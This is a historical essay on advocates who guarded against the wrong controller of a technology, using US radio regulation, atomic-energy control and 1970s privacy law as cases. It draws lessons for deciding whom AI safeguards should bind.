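# Technology risk advocates who guarded against the wrong controlling actor, and what their record implies for AI safety

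## What it means to guard against the wrong actor, with radio as an example

Technology risk advocates, who have included scientists, hobbyists, lawyers and politicians, press for limits on a new technology because they expect someone to misuse it. The limits they seek depend on whom they expect to control it. They might ask for civilian oversight if they fear the army, or for antitrust action or public ownership if they fear a large company. Over the past century or so, American advocates worried about radio, the atomic bomb, computer databanks, genetic engineering and the internet won or proposed safeguards aimed at one party. Then a different party took control, or the same one regained it in a way the safeguards didn't prevent. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, now have to make a similar guess about AI systems, the companies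 that train them and governments.

Four terms help compare such cases. The controlling actor is the state, firm, group of users or other party that in practice decides what people do with a technology. A guard is a law, treaty, licence, institution or technical measure meant to stop an actor from misusing it. The guarded actor is the one that the guard binds or that its designers meant to stop. An unguarded actor is one that could also control the technology but that the guard doesn't cover. For example, under a law against police wiretaps, the police are the guarded actor and the telephone company is an unguarded actor.

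### Why advocates have to guess

Safeguards are easiest to set up early, when it is least clear what they should do. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). At the start, a rule meets little resistance because few people have money or habits tied up in the technology, but nobody can yet show what harm the rule would prevent. By the time the harm is plain, companies, workers and customers have come to rely on the technology and will fight to keep it as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats these groups as the main obstacle to controlling a technology late.

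Collingridge was writing about harmful consequences in general, but his reasoning also applies to the narrower question of who will control a technology. When a technology is young, many actors could end up owning it, and none of them has a business to lose yet. By the time the owner is obvious, it has a business and lawyers to defend it.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a true dilemma. Collingridge himself did not think it hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can easily correct. If he was right, advocates can recover from a wrong first guess about which actor to guard against, provided the safeguard is easy to change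 afterwards.

### Five questions and three errors

The same five questions can be put to any case of this kind:

1. Whom did the advocates fear?
2. What guard did they win, and whom did it bind?
3. Who came to control the technology?
4. Did anyone at the time name that actor?
5. Did the guard help, fail or do harm?

Asking whether anyone predicted which actor would end up in control helps to separate bad luck from inattention. If nobody did, the advocates could hardly have done better, but if someone had published a warning, they could have used it.

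Advocates can go wrong in three ways. They can name the wrong actor, for example by restricting the state while a firm takes control. They can name the right actor but miss another route to the same power, as when the police stop tapping phone lines but buy the recordings from the telephone company. Or they can create a new body to keep the feared actor out, and that body becomes the controlling actor. Restricting more parties helps with the first mistake. The second calls for a rule about the conduct itself, whoever carries it out, and the third calls for limits on the new body from the start.

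### The Navy's bid for American radio

In 1912 radio was mostly a way to send Morse code from one point to another. Companies, the Navy and thousands of amateurs used it, and many of the amateurs were boys and young men. *Radio's Lessons For the Internet* quotes the historian Susan Douglas on the hope in 1899 that wireless might be a "truly democratic, decentralized communication technology". The sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 damaged that hope, because the press blamed amateurs for garbled messages about the ship. Congress passed a radio law on 13 August 1912 (Lewis 1931, *Radio Laws of the U.S*). The law allowed the president to close or take over stations in time of war, public peril or disaster, and it normally restricted amateurs to a wavelength of 200 metres.

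By 1913 naval leaders were lobbying for a government monopoly of transmitters, according to Wave Farm's *United States Early Radio History* (2007). The fullest account of what followed is *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (1963), by Linwood Howeth, a retired naval captain. According to Howeth, a committee of government departments proposed a law in November 1916 that would let government stations compete for paying traffic while the Secretary of Commerce set the private companies' rates. In December the Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to go further by buying every commercial station within two years and licensing no more.

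American Marconi led the opposition. It was the subsidiary of a British firm and, by 1912, the only important radio operating company left in the United States. Its allies included prominent engineers and a young Marconi employee named David Sarnoff, who protested at the November meeting. Most amateur associations joined them, but the American Radio Relay League, under President Hiram Percy Maxim, surprised the others by backing the bill.

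The Navy then got much of what it wanted because of the war. On 30 March 1917 Daniels asked for power to buy and run some private stations "in peace and war" (Daniels 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*). On 7 April the Navy took over all radio stations, and it later bought most of the coastal ones. When hearings on the bill resumed in December 1918, a congressman rebuked Daniels for spending the money without Congress's consent. The newspaper report *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill* shows that private companies, equipment makers and the Radio Club of America all testified against government ownership. This time the League fought too, since the bill would have ended amateur radio. It mailed licensed amateurs a blue card asking for help, and many letters and telegrams reached Washington. On 16 January 1919 the House committee unanimously shelved the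 bill.

Amateurs remember this as their victory. In a tribute to Maxim, the American Radio Relay League calls it "an awful battle with the Navy". Howeth gives most of the credit to Marconi's campaign and to the elections of November 1918, which gave Republicans hostile to government ownership control of both houses of Congress. He adds that a naval amendment had already largely satisfied the amateurs. The League had objected to the clause that would have silenced its members but had not addressed Navy ownership. The amateurs helped but probably did not decide the outcome, and the strongest member of their coalition was a company with monopoly ambitions of its own.

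### The guardian the Navy built

With public ownership out of reach, most naval officials began to favor a strong private company under American control. They feared that Britain, which already dominated the world's undersea cables, would dominate radio as well. Their immediate worry was the Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric machine that could send powerful continuous signals across the Atlantic. British Marconi had offered just over $3 million for 24 of them.

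*The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two Navy officers, Rear Admiral Bullard and Stanford Hooper, persuaded General Electric's directors in April 1919 to refuse the sale. The refusal left the firm without a buyer for a machine that had cost over $1 million to develop. The officers and the firm then drafted a charter for a new operating company, including a promise that the Navy would urge Congress to grant the company a monopoly in long-distance radio. Daniels balked because the plan appeared to create a private monopoly and he still wanted a public one. General Electric went ahead without him and incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919.

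RCA's articles of incorporation were meant to guard against British control. Directors and officers had to be American citizens, foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock, and the government could have a say in the company's affairs if the directors agreed. Bullard attended board meetings on the government's behalf. The guard against foreign ownership worked. But RCA had absorbed American Marconi more or less whole. Sarnoff became managing director, and for the staff the main change was their employer's name.

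Within about a year the Navy was complaining about RCA, the company it had created. Naval officials had encouraged a patent agreement of July 1920 between General Electric and the telephone company AT&T, which left RCA as the only seller of the three-element vacuum tube, a part that modern sets needed. RCA refused to supply rival operators, or shipowners who would not lease its equipment or pay for its maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper wrote to RCA's chairman that several people at the company were determined to hold a monopoly of radio apparatus. He had favoured a monopoly in long-distance radio and now wanted two competing companies in the ship-to-shore business. Howeth blames the former Marconi managers for bringing the old firm's tactics with them, though he plainly sympathises with the Navy.

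The history of radio contains all three errors, depending on whose fears one starts from. The opponents of the Navy bill restrained the state, but a firm took control of radio instead. The Navy kept British shareholders out but overlooked Marconi's American staff, who brought the company's business methods back. RCA was created to protect American radio from a foreign monopoly, but it became a domestic monopoly.

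### The networks and the vote of 1934

None of these people was planning for broadcasting. The 1920 patent agreement made no proper provision for it, and the boom of 1922 caught RCA unprepared. In 1925 well over 200 non-profit stations, most of them at colleges and universities, made up about two-fifths of all stations, according to McChesney (1991), *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, a history openly sympathetic to the critics of commercial radio. The two big networks started soon after, RCA's subsidiary NBC in 1926 and CBS in 1927. Few observers, if any, expected them or their advertisers to dominate broadcasting.

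A federal decision did much to bring that about. After a judge struck down the existing licensing system in 1926, stations crowded onto one another's frequencies, and Congress hurriedly passed the Radio Act of February 1927. The act created a Federal Radio Commission to grant licences in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Three commissioners with close ties to the industry worked out a plan in unpublicised sessions with broadcasters and engineers, and the commission issued it in August 1928 as General Order 40. The order reserved 40 of the 90 channels for powerful stations, each with a channel to itself nationwide, and left some 600 other stations to share the remaining 50.

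Licences ran for three months, and anyone could challenge a station for its frequency when its term ended. The commission usually split the hours between the applicants and gave most of them to the one it judged more worthy. It classed stations funded by advertising as serving the general public, and educational and religious ones as "propaganda" stations. A college station that lost hours found it harder to raise money, which made it look weaker at the next challenge. By 1931 NBC and CBS had 30 percent of stations but nearly 70 percent of American broadcasting, measured by hours and transmitting power. By 1934 non-profit stations had 2 percent of air time.

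Daniels had partly identified the actor that took over radio. His annual report for 1920 presented the choice as exclusive government control or a private monopoly, but he was arguing for his own department. Clear warnings about the networks came only after General Order 40. In 1930 Edward Nockels, organised labour's chief lobbyist on broadcasting, said that whoever controlled radio would eventually control the nation. Joy Elmer Morgan, who led a committee of educational organisations, argued that people who feared government censorship were overlooking the private censorship they already had. These critics identified the right actor, but they faced an industry that sold $72 million of advertising in 1934.

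Their best chance came on 15 May 1934, when the Senate debated an amendment by Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield. It would have cancelled existing licences and reallocated the frequencies within six months, with a quarter going to non-profit stations. In the debate (Congressional Record, 1934), Senator Clarence Dill, who was managing the bill, disputed the 2 percent figure because commercial stations also carried educational and religious programmes. He conceded that educators felt less free on air time borrowed from those stations. His main objection was that a high-powered station cost $100,000 to $200,000 to build and, he had heard, nearly as much again each year to run, so the new owners would have to sell most of their valuable hours to advertisers. The amendment would change who owned the stations but leave the pressures on them much as before. Wallace White warned that it would tear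 through American radio like a tornado.

The amendment lost 42 to 23, and Congress told the new Federal Communications Commission to study the idea instead. Dill's argument about money was serious, and it would have applied to poor colleges at any time. White's argument illustrated Collingridge's dilemma. In 1919 the government could have set aside channels with little difficulty, because there was no broadcasting industry to disrupt, but hardly anyone had a reason to ask for them.

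The 1919 campaign against the Navy did what its supporters wanted. It kept the Navy from getting a monopoly on radio and let amateurs keep their hobby. The Navy looks like the wrong actor to guard against only in hindsight, because it had seized every station in the country, bought many of them without asking Congress and said openly that it meant to keep them. The campaign did some harm, because its success pushed naval officers towards RCA. Blaming it for the networks' dominance as well seems a stretch, since that owed so much to what the Radio Commission did nine years later. Its more obvious fault is that it placed no limits on private companies, which is unsurprising since one of them had led it.

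## 1939 to 1954: Atomic scientists fear Germany, then the army

The physicists who first warned about an atomic bomb had less evidence than opponents of the Navy's radio bill, who could point to stations that the Navy had already seized. In 1939 nobody knew whether anyone could build a bomb. The physicists feared that Nazi Germany would succeed first, so some of them urged the United States to start its own programme. After Germany's defeat many of them came to fear the US Army instead. In 1946 they won a law that put civilians in charge of the programme, but by 1960 the country had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons.

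### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began to worry in 1933, before anyone had split a uranium atom. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he realised that if a neutron striking an atom released two more particles, each could strike another atom, in a chain reaction that would release enormous energy. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 suggested that physicists in a few countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists disliked scientific secrecy and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

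In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on it quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" By mid-March their experiments suggested that each split atom released about two neutrons, just enough to make a chain reaction seem possible. That same week German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard's circle cabled Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, proposing that scientists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

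Joliot refused because, according to Weart, he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He and his colleagues also thought a bomb was many years away. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, blames an American letter that had gone to a journal before everyone had joined. Joliot's team then published its measurement of the neutrons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the institute, concludes that this paper led several powers to start weapons programmes.

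Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American journals began sending potentially sensitive papers to a voluntary committee of scientists. Fermi's group withheld its finding that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists gave up on carbon because their own measurement was wrong, and depended on heavy water, which was scarce. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

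Szilard also wanted the American government to act. Einstein (1939) signed the letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which first granted $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved only about $300,000 of uranium research. Smyth traces the decision to expand the work to scientific reviews and encouraging British results in 1941, and Grace doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration. Szilard argued early for an American bomb but did not bring it about single-handedly.

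### What the Alsos mission found

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the bomb. He helped set up an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, that followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far Germany had got. Many scientists believed Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014).

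In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, found the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. According to HistoryNet, the papers showed that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235, the form of uranium they would have needed for a bomb, and had never achieved a chain reaction. They were roughly where the Americans had been in 1940. According to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, records that Goudsmit later called the Strasbourg evidence irrefutable and noted that it came eight months before the first American test.

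The work went on, and Alsos took on the new aim of keeping German scientists and uranium away from the Soviet Union. In March 1945, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant at Oranienburg, in the planned Soviet zone. The following month, Groves's men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, and Groves told his superiors that this seemed to rule out a German bomb in that war.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the bomb project after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own. He asked to go home to Britain and sailed on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He wrote that some of his colleagues stayed to see whether the calculations were right, while others hoped to shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers.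 Most, he wrote, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's story may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that British officials pushed Rotblat out because his Polish citizenship complicated a diplomatic quarrel over foreign scientists. The news from Strasbourg may also have reached few people. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that the general tried to limit its spread so that the scientists would keep working.

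### The appeals of 1945

By the time the scientists in Chicago organised, the government had nearly decided to use the atomic bomb on Japan. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a civilian group advising the president on the bomb, recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning (the museum's *The Franck Report*, 2017). Ten days later Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. They wrote that fear of Germany had been the main reason for building the bomb. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any international agreement and set off an arms race. They expected other countries to catch up with the United States in three or four years.

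On that last point they were more accurate than the government's experts. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, while American officials had thought 1953 was the earliest likely date, according to Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence.

Scientists disagreed about using the bomb on Japan. On 16 June the Science Panel (1945), which included Fermi and the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended telling the Allies, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb before using it. But the panel also cited a duty to save American lives and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The Interim Committee kept to its decision.

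On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues asked Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, another Manhattan Project site. Neither Truman nor his Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima.

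Szilard had supported a bomb that could counter a German one, but in 1945 the government was planning to use it against a country that had none, so he had not exactly changed his mind. This was the third kind of error described for radio, in which a programme meant to protect against the feared actor gives the same power to another. The army had the bombs, and the president could use them without asking the people who had proposed them.

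### The fight over military control

In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill. It would have set up a part-time commission with sweeping powers over atomic research. Serving officers could have sat on the commission or run its operations, and scientists who broke its secrecy rules would have faced long prison terms. The House committee held one day of hearings, then added a second after scientists protested. Szilard testified against the bill on the second day.

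Oppenheimer and Fermi at first supported the bill because they wanted a law quickly. Younger scientists from the wartime laboratories opposed it. They had worked under army rules that kept them from discussing problems with colleagues in other sections, and they didn't want those rules in peacetime. They formed a federation, went to Washington and explained nuclear physics to any member of Congress who would listen. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival one.

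Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five civilians, which took over the laboratories, factories and bombs from the army at the start of 1947. The act also gave the military a liaison committee and scientists a General Advisory Committee. It largely left the number of weapons to the president, who would set production each year for the commission to carry out.

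### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Many of the same scientists also wanted international control, the closest thing in this history to a safeguard that works whoever ends up controlling the technology. Franck and colleagues had suggested rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Oppenheimer helped write for the State Department, went further and proposed an international agency. The agency would run the dangerous activities itself, such as mining uranium and making bomb material, and leave other research to nations and private groups.

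Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the weapons first. Baruch's sequence would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet sequence would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check for cheating. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent (reviewed in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

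Washington did little to reassure them. The army and navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. The Atomic Energy Act then restricted sharing atomic information even with Britain, although the State Department report had said its plan would require some disclosure. But a gentler American offer might also have failed, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and was unlikely to let foreigners run his uranium mines. The UN commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

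### The bomb under civilian control

The stockpile grew quickly under the new commission. The United States had 9 nuclear weapons in 1946, 299 in 1950, 2,422 in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, according to figures the government later declassified. Soviet weapons, the Korean War and cheaper production contributed to the growth. The armed forces asked for much of the increase, but civilian presidents approved it, Congress paid for it and the AEC built the weapons.

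The most direct test of the scientists' influence came after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. All eight members present, including Oppenheimer, the chairman, advised against it. Six wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced", and Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light". The commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme. McMahon, who had sponsored the civilian control law, lobbied hard for the weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952.

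Secrecy also continued after the AEC took over from the army. Wellerstein describes how the commission's first leaders repeatedly tried and failed to rethink the classification rules. In November 1946, just before the handover, Groves wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, recommending that he consider removing employees with "derogatory information" on file. Lilienthal asked why Groves had kept them for so long.

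Groves's letter came up again in 1954, at the AEC's hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. The case against him included old communist associations, lies he had told security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The hearing board found him loyal, but two of its three members recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners voted four to one against restoring it, but relied on his character and associations instead. Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the bomb, dissented. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022.

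Other scientists had seen an adviser's opinion on policy used as evidence in a security case, though it is hard to measure how much advice they held back afterwards. Protest continued outside government, where Rotblat and the chemist Linus Pauling could act without an American security clearance. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957, and Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures against nuclear tests.

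### Which mistake was avoidable?

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany had stopped uranium sales, and it still had Werner Heisenberg and other excellent physicists. One of Szilard's allies later told the broadcaster WGBH that they didn't know where these physicists stood politically. In April 1940 American officials heard that a large part of a Berlin research institute was working on uranium. If the scientists had waited for better evidence, Germany might have had a bomb by the time they got it.

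The scientists could more easily have asked, before building the weapon, for an agreement about what would happen if Germany dropped out. The government had no need to bargain and might have refused, but the scientists had more influence while it was still recruiting them than they did in June 1945.

The second mistake looks even more avoidable, because the scientists already knew that civilians would use the bomb. The Interim Committee had consisted of civilians, and Szilard had written in his own petition that the decision to use the bomb was the president's. A legal limit on the number of weapons would have addressed that problem more directly, though Congress would probably have rejected one once the Soviet Union had the bomb. The scientists did have good reason to dislike army management, and the law they won gave them a formal way to object to the hydrogen bomb and kept nuclear weapons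 in civilian custody for several years. Truman refused to hand the weapons over to the military in 1948, although by 1960 the armed forces held most of them.

The answers to the five questions differ for the two campaigns:

| Question | Against a German bomb | Against army control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the advocates fear? | Nazi Germany | The US Army |
| What guard did they win, and whom did it bind? | Partial secrecy and an American bomb, both aimed at Germany | The Atomic Energy Act, which took the programme away from the army |
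| Who came to control the technology? | The US government, through the army | The president, with Congress and the AEC |
| Did anyone at the time name that actor? | Hardly anyone in 1939; by 1944 Niels Bohr was warning of an East-West arms race | Yes: Szilard's petition named the president, and the Franck Report foresaw a race between governments |
| Did the guard help, fail or do harm? | Secrecy probably helped a little; the bomb had no German bomb to deter, and the US used it on Japan | It helped to keep officers from running research but did not limit the stockpile |

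## 1965 to 1977: Privacy advocates bind federal databanks and leave firms out

Only governments could build atomic bombs, but by the 1960s banks, insurers and credit bureaus were using computers too. American privacy advocates knew that companies kept files on millions of people, but they worried more about the government. The main law they won, the Privacy Act of 1974, covered federal agencies and very few companies. Companies later gathered detailed information about nearly everyone in the country, and federal agencies began to buy it.

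### The National Data Center

In April 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed a federal centre to store the government's statistics in one place. According to Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Déjà Vu*, 20 agencies then held more than 600 major sets of data, stored on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often couldn't tell what data existed. The centre would obtain the tapes, make them compatible and run calculations for researchers, who would normally receive totals, not individual records. By October 1966, two more studies for the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, had endorsed the idea.

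The centre's supporters had trouble explaining why it could not also produce files on individuals. In July 1966 Raymond Bowman of the Budget Bureau repeatedly assured a House subcommittee that nobody meant to arrange the centre's data person by person. But to compare people's incomes with their schooling, for example, the centre would have to match each person's tax record to their census form. Carl Kaysen, who led the third study, told senators in 1967 that the centre could not do its main job unless its records identified people somehow, such as by Social Security number. Zang (2024) suggests in *The Privacy Act of 1974* that Bowman either played this down or saw no danger in it.

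The subcommittee's chairman, Cornelius Gallagher, accepted that nobody was planning to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". The writer Vance Packard told him that an American Big Brother might turn out to be a "relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". *The New York Times* wrote of an Orwellian nightmare. In August 1968 the subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

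The agencies still had their own files, and the government could evidently abuse records without putting them all in one machine. A Senate survey in 1966 had counted more than three billion federal records on individuals. Then it emerged that the army had been sending agents into churches, classrooms and public meetings to take notes on critics of government policy. It stored the results in at least four computers and circulated blacklists to other agencies. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who investigated the army's surveillance, spent four years surveying federal databanks and found 858 of them in 54 agencies.

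At Ervin's hearings in 1971, most witnesses talked about federal files. Arthur Miller, a law professor, also warned that many large corporations kept dossiers on millions of Americans. He said there was growing reason to believe that companies were exchanging these files with one another and with "law enforcement and surveillance groups at all levels of government". He expected Congress would eventually have to apply the rules for federal records to some private ones.

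### Five rules for every computer

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee to study computer records in government and business. Willis Ware, of the RAND Corporation, chaired it by the end, and Miller was a member. Most of the members did not think the problem urgent at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. Their report of July 1973, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of "fair information practice" with five rules:

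1. Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must have a way to find out what is in their records and how the record-keeper uses them.
3. People must have a way to stop a record-keeper from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must have a way to correct their records.
5. Record-keepers must make sure that the information is reliable enough for its intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

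The committee wanted Congress to apply the code to "all automated personal data systems", whether a government or a company ran them. Violators would face criminal penalties, and people could sue them. The third rule would have mattered most for the later trade in personal data, because a company that had collected a customer's details for one purpose would have needed permission to sell them for another.

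### How companies dropped out of the bill

Ervin and his colleagues introduced the first version of the Senate bill, S. 3418, on 1 May 1974. It followed the committee's advice, covering every public or private organisation that kept a system of personal information, and it would have created a federal board that could order violators to stop.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) summarises the arguments that followed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to keep companies in the bill. It pointed out that the five largest credit-reporting companies had files on 54 million people, and that banks were letting investigators see customers' records without a subpoena or notice to the customer. Numerous businesses and trade groups wanted companies left out, arguing that Congress had not held enough hearings on private records, that an existing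 law already regulated credit reports, and that they would have to pass the high costs on to consumers. Most were willing to accept a study.

Some prominent privacy advocates also opposed full coverage. Alan Westin, whose 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom* had helped start the debate, thought it impractical and dangerous to regulate "tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind". He preferred a national commission that would investigate large private systems and press companies to adopt voluntary codes. Richardson, who had set up the HEW committee, agreed that Congress knew too little about private records. According to History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy*, some senators thought a government commission inspecting a company's files would be as bad as the army's spying.

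In September the Senate committee removed most companies from the bill, saying it lacked the time and staff to work out rules for them. The House bill, H.R. 16373, had dealt only with federal agencies from the start. The Senate passed its bill on 21 November and the House passed its own on 11 December. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) explains that the session was about to end, so members settled their differences in informal talks and skipped the usual conference committee. President Ford signed the final bill on 31 December.

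| Version | Whom it bound | Oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3418 as introduced | All government and private organisations with personal information systems | A board that could order violators to stop |
| S. 3418 as the committee revised it | Federal agencies, and some outside systems set up with federal grants or contracts | A commission that could investigate and advise |
| H.R. 16373 | Federal agencies | None |
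| Privacy Act of 1974 | Federal agencies, and contractors running record systems for them | A temporary commission to study the subject |

The final act gave people the right to see and correct many federal records about themselves, and it limited agencies' power to share those records. It also gave law enforcement and intelligence agencies generous exemptions.

Westin's position is hard to reconcile with his other testimony. He told the same senators that if they delayed action on government databanks, agencies would build large systems that would be extremely costly to change later. This was the dilemma that Collingridge published six years later, and Westin's warning applied to companies too. He may have been right that no American regulator could have registered every private file in 1974. But Sweden had passed a law in 1973 that required permits for computer files on people, and later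 in the decade West Germany and France passed laws that covered companies.

### The companies Congress had already regulated

Congress did regulate some private firms. It passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, four years before it regulated federal databanks. The act let credit bureaus supply reports only for certain purposes, such as decisions about loans, insurance and jobs. People could learn what was in their files and dispute mistakes, and a lender who rejected someone because of a report had to name the bureau that had supplied it.

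The law did bind private companies, and still does. But it covered only reports used for particular decisions about a person, so a company that sold marketing lists could stay outside it. It also let credit bureaus give any government agency a person's name, addresses and places of work without the usual justification. In 1974 it gave businesses a reason to say they needed no further regulation. Advocates had identified some of the companies that mattered, but their early success may have made the larger campaign harder to win.

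### What the 1977 commission recommended

The new Privacy Protection Study Commission had to decide whether to extend the Privacy Act to companies. Its members included Ware and the president of the insurer Aetna. In its final report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (July 1977), the commission advised against applying the act wholesale to private business. It proposed separate rules for credit, banking, insurance, medical care and other fields. Most of these rules would let people see and correct their records. For employers, the commission relied largely on voluntary action.

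The commission also wanted to limit what the government could get from companies. The courts had given agencies fairly broad access to company records. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the tax authorities demand a man's employment records from the circus he used to work for, partly because the records belonged to the circus. In 1976 it ruled in *United States v. Miller* that bank customers had no constitutional protection for records held by their banks. The commission proposed that agencies should have to use a subpoena or similar legal process to get such records, and that the person concerned should usually be told. Congress passed a similar law for bank records in 1978, but it did not enact most of the commission's proposals for business.

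*The Privacy Act of 1974*, an appendix to the Privacy Protection Study Commission's final report, has some evidence on whether companies could have afforded the rules. In 1974 officials predicted that the act would cost federal agencies $100 million to set up and $200 million to $300 million a year after that. It actually cost about $29 million to set up and $37 million for the first year. Companies might have faced different costs, but the government's experience suggests that the companies' forecasts deserved some scepticism.

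The appendix also describes a gap in the act, which applied only to records that an agency looked up by the subject's name, number or other identifier. For example, the Interior Department filed some job candidates' records under the names of the congressmen who had recommended them, which kept the records outside the act. Computers widened the gap because they could search for everyone who fitted a description. The Veterans Administration had already produced lists of people for another agency by searching for psychiatric diagnoses, ages and other characteristics.

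### A market in personal data

Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, collect it from loyalty cards, warranty forms, web browsing and public records such as bankruptcies and voter registrations. Governments supply some of those records. Smartphones later added location data, which many apps collect from their users and companies sell through the online advertising business.

Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, argue that the defeat of the National Data Center helped this industry. Without a central government system, they say, private companies filled the gap and the government came to depend on them. This may be part of the explanation, but the credit companies already had tens of millions of files by 1974, and a government archive of statistics would hardly have stopped app makers from selling location data 40 years later. The lack of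 a general privacy law for companies seems a more direct cause.

The government's own advisers described the result in ODNI (2022), a report that was secret until June 2023. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, had asked these outside advisers in 2021 to examine how the intelligence agencies used information that anyone could buy. The report found that the agencies were buying a large amount of this data and that it was useful to them. The data covered nearly everyone and included sensitive details that the government could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. Sellers often removed names, but buyers could often identify people by combining the data with other information.

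The panel also found that the 18 intelligence agencies collectively did not know what data they were buying or how they were using it. It recommended that they first catalogue the data, then set common standards for buying and using it, and write stricter guidance for the most sensitive kinds. According to CBS News, the panel warned that even with proper controls, the purchases could increase the government's power to look into private lives beyond "our constitutional traditions".

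Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, lists some of the contracts. The Defense Intelligence Agency funded another agency's purchase of location data from smartphones, including Americans' phones. An intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security bought access to a Thomson Reuters service with billions of pieces of information, which it used to establish people's identities. Baumohl, who works for a privacy group that campaigns against these purchases, also notes that the panel excluded data sold only to governments, so it did not consider reports that the CIA had paid AT&T more than $10 million a year to search its call records.

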